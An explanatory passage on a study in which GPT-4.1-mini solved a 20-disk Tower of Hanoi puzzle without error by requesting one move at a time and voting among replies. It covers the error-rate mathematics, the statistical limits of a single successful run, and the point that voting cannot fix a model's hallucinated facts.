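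Meyerson and colleagues built a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without making an error. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and asked it for only one move at a time. Each request contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, so it didn't have to keep track of a long history. Needing to do that probably caused many of the failures when Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli asked older models to list strings.

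For each move, the system collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single reply is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that a lead of $k$ votes selects the right one is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

Suppose each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, which is roughly the rate that Meyerson and colleagues found for short replies. A lead of three is then enough for the whole puzzle:

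| Lead required | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Voting reduces errors this quickly only if the errors are independent. Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 random moves twice and found none that the model got wrong both times. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 moves could still have had this problem, or about 315 in the whole puzzle. In the main run, some moves were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more often incorrect. Discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

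A million correct moves, treated as independent trials, are strong evidence that the error rate per move after voting is at most about 3 in a million. The formula predicts 1 in a billion, but the run is too short to confirm that. The run is also only one trial of the whole task, and one success is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. The case for expecting another perfect run therefore rests mainly on the voting records and the formula.

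The task was also narrow. The researchers supplied the strategy, and each position had one correct next move. The system needed over three million replies for a puzzle that, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, a short ordinary program can solve. They wanted to test whether a model could carry out instructions reliably over a long sequence, not whether it could work out what to do.

Voting works only when the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. A model that has learned a rule but sometimes misapplies it meets this condition, but a model asked for a fact it has never seen usually doesn't. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so there was no majority, and more votes would probably only have shown which wrong date it produced most often.
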